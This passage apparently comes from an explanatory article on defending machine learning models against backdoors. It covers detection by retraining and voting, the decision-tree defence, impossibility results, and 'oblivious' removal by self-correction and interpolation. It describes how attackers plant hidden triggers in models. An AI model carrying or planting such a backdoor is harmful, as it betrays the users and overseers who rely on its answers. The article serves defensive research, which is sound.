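To check whether an input triggers a backdoor, the defender labels random inputs with the suspect model, trains a fresh model on them, and compares the two models' answers on the input in question. A rare backdoor probably won't affect any of the training examples, so the fresh model should give the answer the suspect model would have given without the backdoor. The defender repeats this many times and takes a vote. Christiano and colleagues prove that the method runs in polynomial time whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the permitted functions from examples. Even then, their proof uses 922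 votes for a 1% chance of failure, and retraining a large language model that many times is infeasible.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. If the inputs are random bits, about one input in a billion reaches a leaf 30 tests deep. A rare backdoor in a small tree needs such a leaf, so the defender can reject any input that reaches one, without training anything. Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar defences for other models, based on how those models compute an answer, but they have few examples.

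Christiano and colleagues also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to include obfuscated programs. Even their positive results assume a randomly chosen trigger. A real attacker can choose the trigger, which they note would make an undetectable backdoor too easy to plant.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

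*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to washing one's hands without first checking for germs. The method grew out of older work on correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Someone who needs 37 + 25 can get it without asking for it directly. They pick a random number, say 60, and ask for 37 + 60 = 97 and 25 − 60 = 65. They then ask for 97 + 65, which gives 62, the right answer. Each attempt uses three calls and goes wrong at most about 39% of the time, so the most common answer over many attempts is almost certainly right.

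A defender can treat some machine learning models in the same way. If the correct answers follow a nearly linear pattern, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with the input x*, asks the model about those points, and extends the line back to x*. With distances t₁ and t₂ from x* and answers y₁ and y₂, the estimate is

y* = (t₂y₁ − t₁y₂) / (t₂ − t₁)

If the answers at distances 8 and 10 are 26 and 32, y* is 2. Repeating this with new points and taking the median makes it very unlikely that a few corrupted answers affect the result. The method doesn't use the model's own answer at x*, where the attacker may have planted the backdoor.

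The method has strict conditions:

- The model must be accurate on average. The defender can check this with fresh data.
- The correct answers must be close to a known kind of pattern. The proofs cover linear functions, polynomials, and "Fourier-heavy" functions, which include small decision trees.
- The inputs must be spread evenly over a known range.

The method can also magnify small errors. In the example, errors of 0.1 in opposite directions at the two points shift the estimate by 0.9. For a model with 1,000 input numbers, the basic guarantee requires most of the model's answers to be 20,000 times more accurate than the cleaned answer. The method can't yet clean a chatbot, because nobody knows how to describe the right replies to ordinary prompts as a simple pattern of this kind.

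The 2022 paper suggests a simpler defense: add random noise to the input several times and average the model's answers. This works when the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that a malicious maker who wants to control the model's answer to one input can also corrupt its answers to all nearby inputs, so the average would be wrong. Their method avoids this by querying random points from the whole range of inputs.

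### What a test can still establish

If the lattice assumptions hold, no test can distinguish backdoored models from clean ones for all weights from all makers. Such a test would have to work on networks with cosine features or a fixed random first layer, and the proofs show that this is impossible. A company could refuse all such networks, but it would reject clean ones too and still have no guarantee about the rest. It therefore can't certify arbitrary weights from a maker it doesn't trust.

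A test that fails against a model's maker may still work against an intruder who can only slip examples into someone else's training data. The attacks that defeated Khilar's token scores required control over which layers the training changed or what it rewarded, and such an intruder doesn't have that control.
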